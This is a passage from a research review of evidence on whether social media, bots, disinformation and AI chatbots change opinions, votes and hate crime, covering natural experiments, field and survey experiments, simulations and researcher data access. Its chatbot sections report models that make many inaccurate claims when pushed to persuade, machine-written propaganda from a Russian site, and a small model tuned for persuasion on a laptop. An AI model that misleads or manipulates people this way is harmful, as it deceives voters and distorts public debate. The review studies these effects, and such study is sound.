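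Andres and Slivko compared tweets by followers of Germany's AfD with tweets by followers of Austria's Freedom Party, a similar party in a country where Germany's NetzDG law did not apply. After the law took effect, the German followers posted about 10% fewer original hateful tweets on migration and religion, or roughly one fewer per person every two months. Their tweets on other subjects did not change. The sample was small, at 1,337 people, and some of them may have moved their hateful posts to platforms that the law did not cover.

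Jiménez Durán and colleagues report a larger change. Among users whose tweets about refugees had been the most toxic before the law, toxicity fell by 19% compared with other users. Some of that fall may have happened without the law, because people chosen for an extreme score usually score closer to average the next time. Toxicity fell by about 5% among AfD followers, whom the economists did not choose by their past tweets. This estimate is more reliable and closer to what Andres and Slivko found. The data contained only tweets that were still online, so neither figure separates the effect of deletion from that of people choosing their words more carefully.

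In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), Müller and Schwarz argue that such rules should enforce existing law and create no new limits on speech. They also suggest that language models could soften the wording of hateful posts, which might distort debate less than deleting them. The German studies tested deletion, so they don't show whether a softened post attacking refugees would do less harm.

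### Russia and the United States

A result from one country during one refugee crisis may not apply elsewhere. In a paper first circulated in 2019, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied VK, Russia's main social network. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had studied at St Petersburg State University, and his fellow students were among the first to join. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years than in the years just before and after later had more VK users. The method resembles the use of the Texas festival to study Twitter's effect on votes.

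More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before VK existed, but made no clear difference in cities with little nationalism. This supports Müller and Schwarz's view that social media spreads hatred that is already there. As with the German law, the effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators. Unlike the German study, the Russian one found that social media had also changed attitudes, making young and less educated people more hostile to other ethnic groups. Both findings could be right, because the German survey covers a few years after some posts disappeared, while the Russian estimate reflects years of using a network.

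*From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, by Müller and Schwarz, uses the festival design. They find that anti-Muslim hate crimes rose by a sizeable amount in US counties with more Twitter users after Trump's 2016 primary campaign. Trump's tweets about Muslims were also followed within days by more xenophobic tweets from his followers, more mentions of Muslims on cable news and more hate crimes. Since cable news reacted too, some of the people who committed those crimes may have heard about the tweets on television.

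The same method therefore suggests that Twitter both lowered Trump's vote and raised anti-Muslim violence. Both effects are possible because a few hundred people can raise the number of hate crimes, while an election result depends on millions. A tweet that puts off most moderates can still encourage a few extremists. The experiments that measured Facebook users' average opinions would probably have missed an effect on violence, because if one user in 100,000 became dangerous, a survey of 20,000 people would most likely include none of them.

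### Hateful, false or highly ranked?

Müller and Schwarz counted posts that contained the word "refugee", whether they were true or false. One of their examples falsely suggests that refugees were part of a plot to wipe out German genes. Other posts presumably discussed the Cologne assaults, which really happened. If both kinds of post inflamed readers, removing the false ones would have prevented only part of the violence, and the study cannot estimate how much.

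The German law doesn't settle this either, because it required platforms to judge whether a post was illegal. A false story about a crime by an unnamed refugee could be legal, and a call to burn down a refugee home would be illegal whether or not the post's factual claims were true.

Bots play almost no part in this research. The AfD ran its page openly, and the economists treated its users as real local residents. A few accounts posted so often that the economists capped their totals to keep them from distorting the results. Nobody checked whether those accounts belonged to obsessive supporters or to bots.

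The outages also don't isolate the effect of the feed algorithm. When Facebook goes down, users lose groups, private messages and the AfD's page as well as the ranked feed, and they would lose the feed even if it were chronological. The draft found a stronger link with hate crime in places where AfD page users received more likes and comments. Engagement ranking could produce that pattern by showing popular posts to more people, but so could a close-knit local group whose members encourage one another. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to change the ranking in only some towns while everything else on the site kept working.

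Only Facebook could have done this, and it also had the records of who saw which posts. Its data couldn't show whether a post moved anyone to violence, but it could have replaced the German study's Nutella page with a true count of Facebook users in each town, and shown how many of them saw the AfD's posts because the algorithm had recommended them. The journalist Max Read, whom Newton quotes, was therefore too optimistic when he complained in 2018 that the company could answer every question about the study from its own data "in a couple hours".

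## Experiments on how far a message can move opinion

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a single message, which natural experiments rarely do. Researchers show a message to randomly chosen participants, show the others nothing or something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same questions about a belief or a voting intention.

Survey experiments tend to exaggerate what one message does in real life. Their results apply only to people who have read the message attentively. Participants are usually paid, so most read to the end, and they answer a few minutes later without having heard the other side. At home, the same people might scroll past the message, or see a rebuttal the next day and forget both before voting. But a real campaign can repeat its message for months, which few experiments do.

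### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Field experiments avoid much of this problem. A campaign randomly chooses which voters will get its leaflets, phone calls or visits, and researchers later compare how the chosen voters and the rest vote or plan to vote. Both groups live through the same election, with the same news and rival advertising. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. They also ran nine experiments on door-to-door canvassing by the organisation Working America, and the average effect was again zero.

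When campaigns contacted voters many months before an election, researchers who measured the effect immediately found that some had changed their minds, but the effect faded before election day. Contact close to the vote usually failed to persuade people even in the short term. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have already heard the arguments they care about and can rely on party labels. Campaigns were more successful in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them.

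Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence on it. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) later tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in surveys of about 34,000 people. On average, the advertisements changed vote choice by less than one percentage point, even though participants had just watched them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, give the same figure as a realistic estimate for political advertising in general.

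### Matching the message to the person

Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch relied on the idea that a message works better when it suits the recipient's personality. The best-known evidence for this comes from Matz and colleagues (2017), who ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached about 3.5 million people. They used Facebook "likes" to target groups such as extraverts and introverts with advertisements for cosmetics or phone games. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that did not.

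Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's delivery system, not chance, had decided who saw which advertisement. An invented example shows how this can create a false result. Suppose keen buyers of cosmetics click on 2% of advertisements and other people on 1%, whatever the wording. Facebook delivers the matched advertisement to an audience that is 80% keen buyers, and the mismatched one to an audience that is 40% keen buyers. The click rates will be 1.8% and 1.4%, so the matched advertisement gets 29% more clicks even though its wording made no difference.

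Later experiments controlled which messages each person saw, and found little benefit from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had language models write messages about controversial American issues, and found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no significant overall advantage for tailored messages. One possible reason is that the models' picture of their audience is inaccurate. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a test of nine models, none of which accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States.

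Better information about the reader did not help much either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave chatbots each participant's opinion on the issue and written reasons for holding it. Some versions also used details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the chatbots' effect on average, and never more than one point. Because these experiments tailored messages to people's opinions and backgrounds rather than their personality scores, they don't rule out a benefit from personality matching, but they make a large one unlikely.

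Campaigns may gain more by choosing whom to contact. Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which kinds of voter its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those voters. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). The method needs a lot of money and worked only in some elections, but it shows that canvassing can have a real effect on a particular group even when its average effect is zero. Kim and colleagues make the same point about social media, citing a large field experiment in which a campaign had no average effect but mobilised some groups more than others.

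### False stories and machine-written propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write three new ones on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Several of the claims were false, and others were debatable.

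| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim (16 of 18) | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from improved instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three such articles on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because the researchers chose the best articles by how many readers had agreed with them, and some of those articles would have ranked highest by luck. The other results are good evidence that even an early language model, with a little human help, could match what propagandists were already producing.

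The original articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points, far more than any campaign advertisement changes votes. Most readers probably knew little about the subjects and had no reason to doubt what they read, whereas voters know much more about presidential candidates and are usually loyal to a party. The survey also measured agreement right after people read the articles, so it cannot show how many would still have believed the claims a month later.

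A Russian operation provided a test outside the laboratory. Its website DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet, helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The site published such stories alongside ordinary news copied from other sites. In September 2023 it began using a language model to rewrite the copied articles, and accidentally published some of its instructions to the model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found that after the switch the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects.

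Researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine that a disinformation site had published before and after it began using an AI model. Both sets of articles persuaded readers, and the difference between them was not significant. The site published more after it adopted the model, but its owners may have made other changes at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

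Readers also rated the site equally credible in both periods. These ratings are weaker evidence than a change in belief because, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out, people can think well of a message without changing their attitudes.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another experiment, in which Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were true or false. Participants scored 0.92 out of 1 on false tweets written by people and 0.89 on false tweets written by GPT-3. According to the paper, this means that the model was better at misinforming people, but the difference is tiny. The participants were also looking for falsehoods, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't doing.

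In a study first circulated in 2021, Barari, Lucas and Munger found that fake videos convinced many Americans of political scandals that had never happened, but fake audio and written headlines about the same scandals worked about as well. This suggests that a convincing fake does not need to be a video, even though people trust what they see. Video fakes have become much easier to make since the study.

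### Conversations with chatbots

Language models can answer a reader's objections, which the bots of 2016 could not do because they were poor at conversation. In December 2025, two teams that shared several members published large experiments on whether this ability makes language models more persuasive.

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US election, they assigned 2,306 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). About a third of the effect remained a month later.

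Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. By the same measure, the pro-Trump chatbot's effect was only about one and a half times that of an advertisement. Most participants could move a little along the scale and still vote as they had planned, so a 3.9-point shift doesn't mean that 3.9% of them switched candidates.

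In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. That fits the finding from field experiments that voters are easier to persuade when they have no party label to follow. But the lack of a party label doesn't explain the results from Canada and Poland, where the chatbots argued for well-known party politicians. Perhaps Americans were harder to persuade about Trump and Harris because they had already heard so much about them.

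The other team, led by Kobi Hackenburg, had 19 language models discuss 707 policy issues with British adults in more than 91,000 conversations. The models moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points on average. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Much of the difference between those 9.4 points and the zero from campaign field experiments probably comes from the setting, in which paid participants consider a policy question and answer at once, rather than from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word message instead of holding a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, so the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points.

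### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. Their effect was 10.6 points when they were told to concentrate on information, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

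The more claims a model made, the less accurate those claims tended to be. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings.

| | Average of all settings | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, percentage points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

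The chatbot made about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average setting and between six and seven in the most persuasive one. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the estimated change in opinion was 26.5 points.

The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. A propagandist could therefore spread a lot of false information just by telling a chatbot to persuade people, and would gain little from telling it to lie.

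Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the experiments don't show how people would react to a chatbot posing as a person.

Smaller models can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then used it to choose from at least 12 replies that a small open model drafted at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Such a model can run on a laptop, where AI companies can't monitor its use.

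### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Propagandists have long been able to hire people to argue, so it matters whether chatbots are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations, mostly about British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand.

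| Persuader | Change in opinion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won by producing more material. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

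Persuaders again lost little by making false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because people gave up real money, although the amounts were small.

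Most of these effects faded. The researchers questioned 2,782 people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A conversation in spring might therefore still have some effect by an autumn election, but only a small part of the effect measured on the day of the conversation.

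### More partisan and more polite on Reddit

People also use chatbots to write their own political comments. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The change was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side, but comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

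The move towards the extremes came mainly from occasional commenters, whose comments showed the most signs of machine writing. Comments with those signs tended to echo the post they answered, which reinforced agreement between people on the same side more than it softened disagreement between opponents.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models increase polarisation over issues while reducing affective polarisation. But they measured what people posted, not their opinions or how they felt about the other side. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a comment may sound more partisan and more polite even if their opinions and feelings haven't changed. The researchers scored each comment's partisanship by comparing its phrases with speeches in Congress, so more formal political language could also have raised the scores.

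The study was also not an experiment, since ChatGPT became available to everyone at once. The researchers' checks make it unlikely that the 2022 midterm elections explain the results. Hostility also fell in comments that seemed to be written entirely by humans, which the researchers attribute to politer conversation spreading through the forum. A change in moderation or in who used the forum could have had the same effect.

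### Getting people to pay attention

Language models remove several limits that applied to propaganda in 2016. One model can write fluently in many languages, vary its wording and argue with thousands of people at once, but people still have to read what it writes. The chatbot conversations in the 2026 opinion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to take part. Rand calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all "a high bar to clear".

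Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that online messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A weak message that reaches ten million people can therefore change more minds than a very persuasive one that reaches ten thousand.

For example, suppose a campaign gets 2% of the other side's voters to have a long conversation with its chatbot. The conversation wins over 10% of them, and a third of those still support the campaign on election day. The campaign would gain about seven of every 10,000 voters on the other side. If the two sides are equal in size, that is about 0.03% of all voters, or a quarter of the shift that would have reversed Trump's win in Michigan in 2016. These assumptions are generous, since few people would choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot for 15 minutes, and the other side could use a chatbot too.

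Research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

Hundreds of millions of people use popular chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company running such a chatbot could influence a political contest by deciding which positions its model will argue for. A person who returned to the same chatbot every day could also hear its arguments again before the effect of the last conversation had faded. Experiments on single conversations cannot measure how much this repetition would add.

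## Why the effects are hard to attribute

Some problems affect almost all of this research, whatever the method. Better data or larger samples would ease several of them, but fixing one often makes another worse.

### Evidence about one thing, claims about another

People often cite studies of social media in general as evidence about disinformation or bots, which can make disinformation look more or less harmful than it is. The German study of attacks on refugees did not separate false posts from true ones, so it can't show that disinformation caused the attacks. The Texas festival study counted Twitter users of every kind, so it can't show that Russian accounts failed to help Trump.

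Many studies count shares and treat them as exposure, because platforms have published likes and shares more readily than records of what people saw. But people share different things from what they read. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of links on Facebook in the United States. Among links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. A researcher who looked only at widely shared links would therefore overstate the proportion almost threefold.

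Counting links to low-credibility sources can overstate or understate the amount of misleading content, because those outlets publish some true stories and reputable outlets publish some misleading ones. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes an analysis of the five most-read articles about vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. The five included stories with misleading headlines from reputable outlets, and far more people saw these stories than saw all the vaccine posts flagged as misinformation.

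The best way to attribute an effect is to run an experiment that changes only the suspected cause. The 2020 experiment that showed people 70% less content from untrustworthy sources came close, but it also reduced the true stories they saw from those sources. A platform could test the effect of bots in the same way by hiding posts by suspected bots from a random group of users, but errors in bot detection would make the effect harder to measure.

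### Effects too small to detect

A shift of half a percentage point can decide a close election, but an experiment needs a huge number of people to detect it. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

people per group = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who vote for a candidate and *d* is the change the researcher wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size at the 5% significance level. In a near-even race *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25, so detecting a half-point change requires 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.005², or 160,000 people in each group.

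| Shift in the vote | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 |

By this formula, the 2020 Facebook deactivation experiment, with nearly 20,000 participants, was large enough to detect a shift of slightly over 2 points. It was too small to detect a half-point shift, which would have been enough to reverse Trump's win in Wisconsin in 2016.

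An effect is much harder to detect if few people see the message. Suppose a false story shifts the vote by half a percentage point among those who see it, but only one person in ten sees it. The average shift across the whole group is then 0.05 percentage points, and a researcher would need 16 million people in each group to detect it.

Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote greatly reduces the sample needed, because most of them will do what they said. If their earlier answers predict 80% of the variation in the final vote, the required sample falls from 160,000 to 32,000. Researchers can also pool similar experiments, or report the largest effect consistent with their data, as Eady and colleagues did for the Russian tweets.

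Researchers could also study the few people who see most of the false material. Budak and colleagues cite research in which 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels, and another study in which under 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content. Effects may be larger in such groups, but experimenters will find it hard to change what their members see. When Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users' total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they went to similar sites instead.

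### Effects on people outside the experiment

An experiment can change one person's feed, but that person's friends, newspapers and politicians stay the same. Suppose reading a false story about a party lowers a person's rating of that party by 2 points, and gossip about the story lowers everyone's rating by another point. Researchers who hide the story from half of its potential readers will measure a difference of 2 points, because both halves hear the gossip. The story's full effect on the people who read it is 3 points.

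Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Thinking clearly about misinformation* that researchers often miss indirect influence. Several dubious sources can feed one misleading story, and news organisations that would never cite those sources may repeat the gist of it. Their example is "Pizzagate", a 2016 conspiracy theory that falsely linked prominent Democrats to child abuse at a Washington pizzeria and reached many people through mainstream coverage.

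Indirect effects can also reduce a false story's influence. If journalists expose the story and embarrass the campaign behind it, the story's total effect will be smaller than its effect on readers who saw only the story.

Researchers can capture these effects by comparing whole towns or networks of friends, as the studies of outages and of the Texas festival did. But two neighbours who read the same local paper provide less independent information than two strangers. An experiment that randomly assigns 100 towns with a million residents in total therefore gives much less precise estimates than one that assigns a million strangers individually, which makes small effects even harder to detect.

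### Simulated societies

Some researchers avoid the problem by using agent-based models, which simulate a society on a computer. Each simulated person follows rules about whom to listen to, what to share and when to speak. Researchers can run the same society with and without bots, or change everyone's feed, which they can't do with a real country.

One such model, published in 2019, uses the "spiral of silence", a theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them, which makes the other side look even larger. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2–4% of participants could be enough to tip the balance of voiced opinion in two out of three cases, depending on how densely people were connected and where the bots sat in the network. People on the losing side could fall silent without changing their minds.

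Other models suggest different strategies for bot operators. In the spiral-of-silence model, the best-connected participant determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time, which suggests that position in the network matters a great deal. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Information Pollution by Social Bots*, modelled how bots lower the quality of the information that people share, and found that targeting random users did more damage than targeting well-connected ones. A third model suggests that bots with little direct contact with humans may spread falsehoods more effectively, because the few people they reach then influence others. These models address somewhat different questions, so they don't flatly contradict one another, but an investigator can't use any of them to determine which strategy worked in 2016.

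#### A ranking that learns from clicks

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026, first circulated in 2025), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested a model on real people. They began by measuring how 432 Americans chose from lists of ten news articles about the same event, each labelled with its political leaning. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%. People preferred articles from their own side, and about half of those with extreme views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

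The researchers put these habits into a simple loop:

1. A user clicks on an article, which adds 1 to its popularity.
2. If the user would also like or share it, the article gets a bonus.
3. The system moves popular articles up the list that it shows the next user.
4. With personalisation, left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each get a separate list, based on the clicks of their own group.

People with extreme views like and share more, so a ranking bonus for likes and shares moves the articles they prefer higher, and more moderate people on the same side then see those articles first. In simulations, both the bonus and personalisation made people's choices more extreme and more divided, and personalisation had the larger effect.

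A second experiment with 1,534 people gave similar results. Personalised lists with a large bonus raised clicks on extreme articles from a person's own side by about 20% compared with one shared list based only on clicks. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. This experiment lets one user's behaviour affect the next, which experiments on separate feeds do not.

The experiment is good evidence that the loop can work, but it tested an extreme version. With the bonus set at 100, an article that a user would like or share gained 101 times as much popularity as one the user only clicked on. Participants also had to choose one article from every list, while real users can scroll past them all. The experiment changed the bonus and the personalisation together, so only the simulations separate their effects. It measured clicks on articles from real news outlets, not belief in false stories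 or dislike of the other side.

#### Simulated users who can write

Newer simulations use language models to simulate social media users. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 simulated users the age, income, religion and politics of real respondents to an American survey. The users could post about news stories, repost other users' posts and follow accounts. By the end, about 92% of follows were between users in the same political camp, and the top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers.

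Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such patterns can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement ranking. But their main simulation did favour engagement, since half of each feed consisted of posts by strangers that had already attracted many reposts. A variant that put those posts in chronological order supports the conclusion better. The most popular user's following fell from about 203 to 56, but users still overwhelmingly followed their own side. Another variant, which favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning, lowered the share of same-side follows only to about 87%.

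The simulation is therefore evidence that a network can split into camps without engagement ranking. It measured only whom users followed and reposted, so it cannot show whether they came to hate one another. The advantage for more partisan users was also tiny. In the main simulation, the correlation between partisanship and follower numbers was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation.

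A language model may also have learned from its training text that Democrats follow Democrats. The simulated users would then be repeating a familiar pattern instead of showing how it arises. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, a review of this kind of research, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) warn of this problem and of models that exaggerate stereotypes of social groups. They found that many studies had checked their simulations only by asking whether the behaviour looked believable.

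Small design choices in a simulation can also change its outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people with fixed views on AI regulation. When they slightly increased the initial share of like-minded connections, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%, enough to turn a mostly mixed network into a mostly divided one. Other choices, such as how much the simulated people remembered, made no significant difference. In a separate cooperation game, writing the same character description as a list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model and by about 1 point with another.

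Researchers have begun to compare simulations with experiments on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes Meta staff, simulated 13,835 users of X and tested three ways of drawing them to verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best in the simulation. The team compared the results for another method, adding more news to the feed, with a study of real people and found effects in the same direction. This is encouraging for using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people first, but the result for moving news up, which matters most for platforms, has not been checked in this way.

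Even a realistic model can show only that something is possible. Larooij and Törnberg's review says such models give "sufficient explanations, not necessary ones", because different rules can produce the same pattern. A divided network could result from bots, ranking or people's own choices, and a separate model could reproduce it from each cause. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes a stricter test, which requires one model to match several observed patterns at once. A model of bots might have to reproduce the size of retweet cascades, the timing of human replies and the number of people who stay silent. Fewer sets of rules would pass this test, though more than one still might.

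### Platforms that change before results appear

Platforms can change their software in a day, years before research on it is published. Budak and colleagues submitted their review in October 2021 and published it in June 2024, and in between Twitter changed owners and became X. They note that social media may have done more harm before Facebook responded to criticism after the 2016 US election and YouTube did so in 2019. Most of the best experiments came later, so they may have tested a less harmful product than the one that alarmed people.

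Bot behaviour also changed over time. The Social Science Research Council describes research by Luceri and colleagues on Twitter bots in the 2016 and 2018 American election campaigns. The bots' activity patterns differed clearly from those of people in 2016 but were strikingly similar in 2018. A detector trained on the 2016 campaign could miss many bots in 2018 and make it look as if their numbers had fallen.

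A platform can change in the middle of a study, as Facebook did when it introduced emergency measures in 2020. A public log of major ranking changes would let researchers account for them. Repeating the same experiment also helps. Researchers have paid people to leave Facebook around elections in 2018, 2020 and 2022, so they can check which results hold up as the platform changes. They can also use browser extensions to repeat experiments without the company's permission.

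### Getting the data

Much of the research on Twitter relied on free access to its data, which the company ended in 2023. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. CrowdTangle showed likes and shares but not what individual users saw. Its closure made the spread of posts harder to study, but the larger gap, in data on exposure, already existed. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that platforms have cut back on sharing data, particularly in the Global South, and that some American research centres closed after lawsuits over their work on misinformation.

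The European Union has tried to replace voluntary access with a legal right. Its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes under Article 40 of the Act, one to public data and one to internal data such as moderation records and logs of which posts people saw. Both are for research on "systemic risks", which include risks to elections and public debate.

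| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests who disclose their funding and can protect the data | Researchers who meet those conditions, belong to a research institution and pass official vetting |
| Who receives the request | The platform | A national regulator |
| Results so far | Uneven access | Nobody had received data by 20 May 2026 |

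Researchers who requested public data in the first year faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Access differs widely between companies. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that YouTube let approved researchers collect public data automatically, while LinkedIn had published very little about what it offered.

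Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data since 28 October 2025, after the European Commission adopted detailed rules that July. One team applied for TikTok data that day through the Dutch regulator, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator, which oversees TikTok because the company's European base is in Ireland, rejected the application on 19 February 2026. The team had failed five of the seven criteria, including proof of their independence from commercial interests and of their data security. Two members had taken part in an earlier trial of the procedure, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the failure.

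Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had yet obtained data. A Commission official told her the process was improving. The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help get the first requests under way.

If the system works, records of what people saw could replace many of the rough measures researchers now use. Researchers would still need random assignment, though, and Article 40 gives them a right to data without letting them require a platform to change anyone's feed.

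### Mostly Western evidence

The best data come from the United States and Europe, where platforms also spend the most on moderation. Budak and colleagues report that in 2020 only 13% of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States. In 2021 Facebook operated in 110 languages but had human reviewers for only 70. A study that finds no harm in the United States is therefore weak evidence about the effects in Ethiopia or Myanmar.

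Leaving Facebook can have opposite effects in different countries. Doing so before the 2020 election may have slightly reduced Americans' dislike of the other party. In an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina that Budak and colleagues cite, people who left Facebook viewed other ethnic groups less favourably afterwards. Perhaps Facebook had given them contact with members of those groups, whom they seldom met in a country still divided after a war.

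Budak and colleagues think effects may well be larger in countries with little reliable news or weak moderation, but few studies have compared countries directly. The remedy is to run the same study design in several countries, as the 3G study did in 116. Europe's new law will help less with this because, although researchers anywhere can in principle apply, their projects must concern risks within the EU.

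### Harm done by the alarm

A disinformation campaign can damage trust without persuading anyone, if enough people believe it has persuaded others. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to a survey that Budak and colleagues cite. But a study of Twitter during the 2016 campaign found that 6.7% of the political links people saw came from untrustworthy sources. The two figures measure different things, but different definitions alone can't easily explain so large a gap.

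Tay and colleagues cite research by Nisbet, Mortenson and Li which found that people who think election misinformation influences others are less satisfied with democracy. The Internet Research Agency's stated goal was to spread distrust of the American political system. Exaggerated reports of its influence could therefore have served that goal, even if its posts changed no votes.

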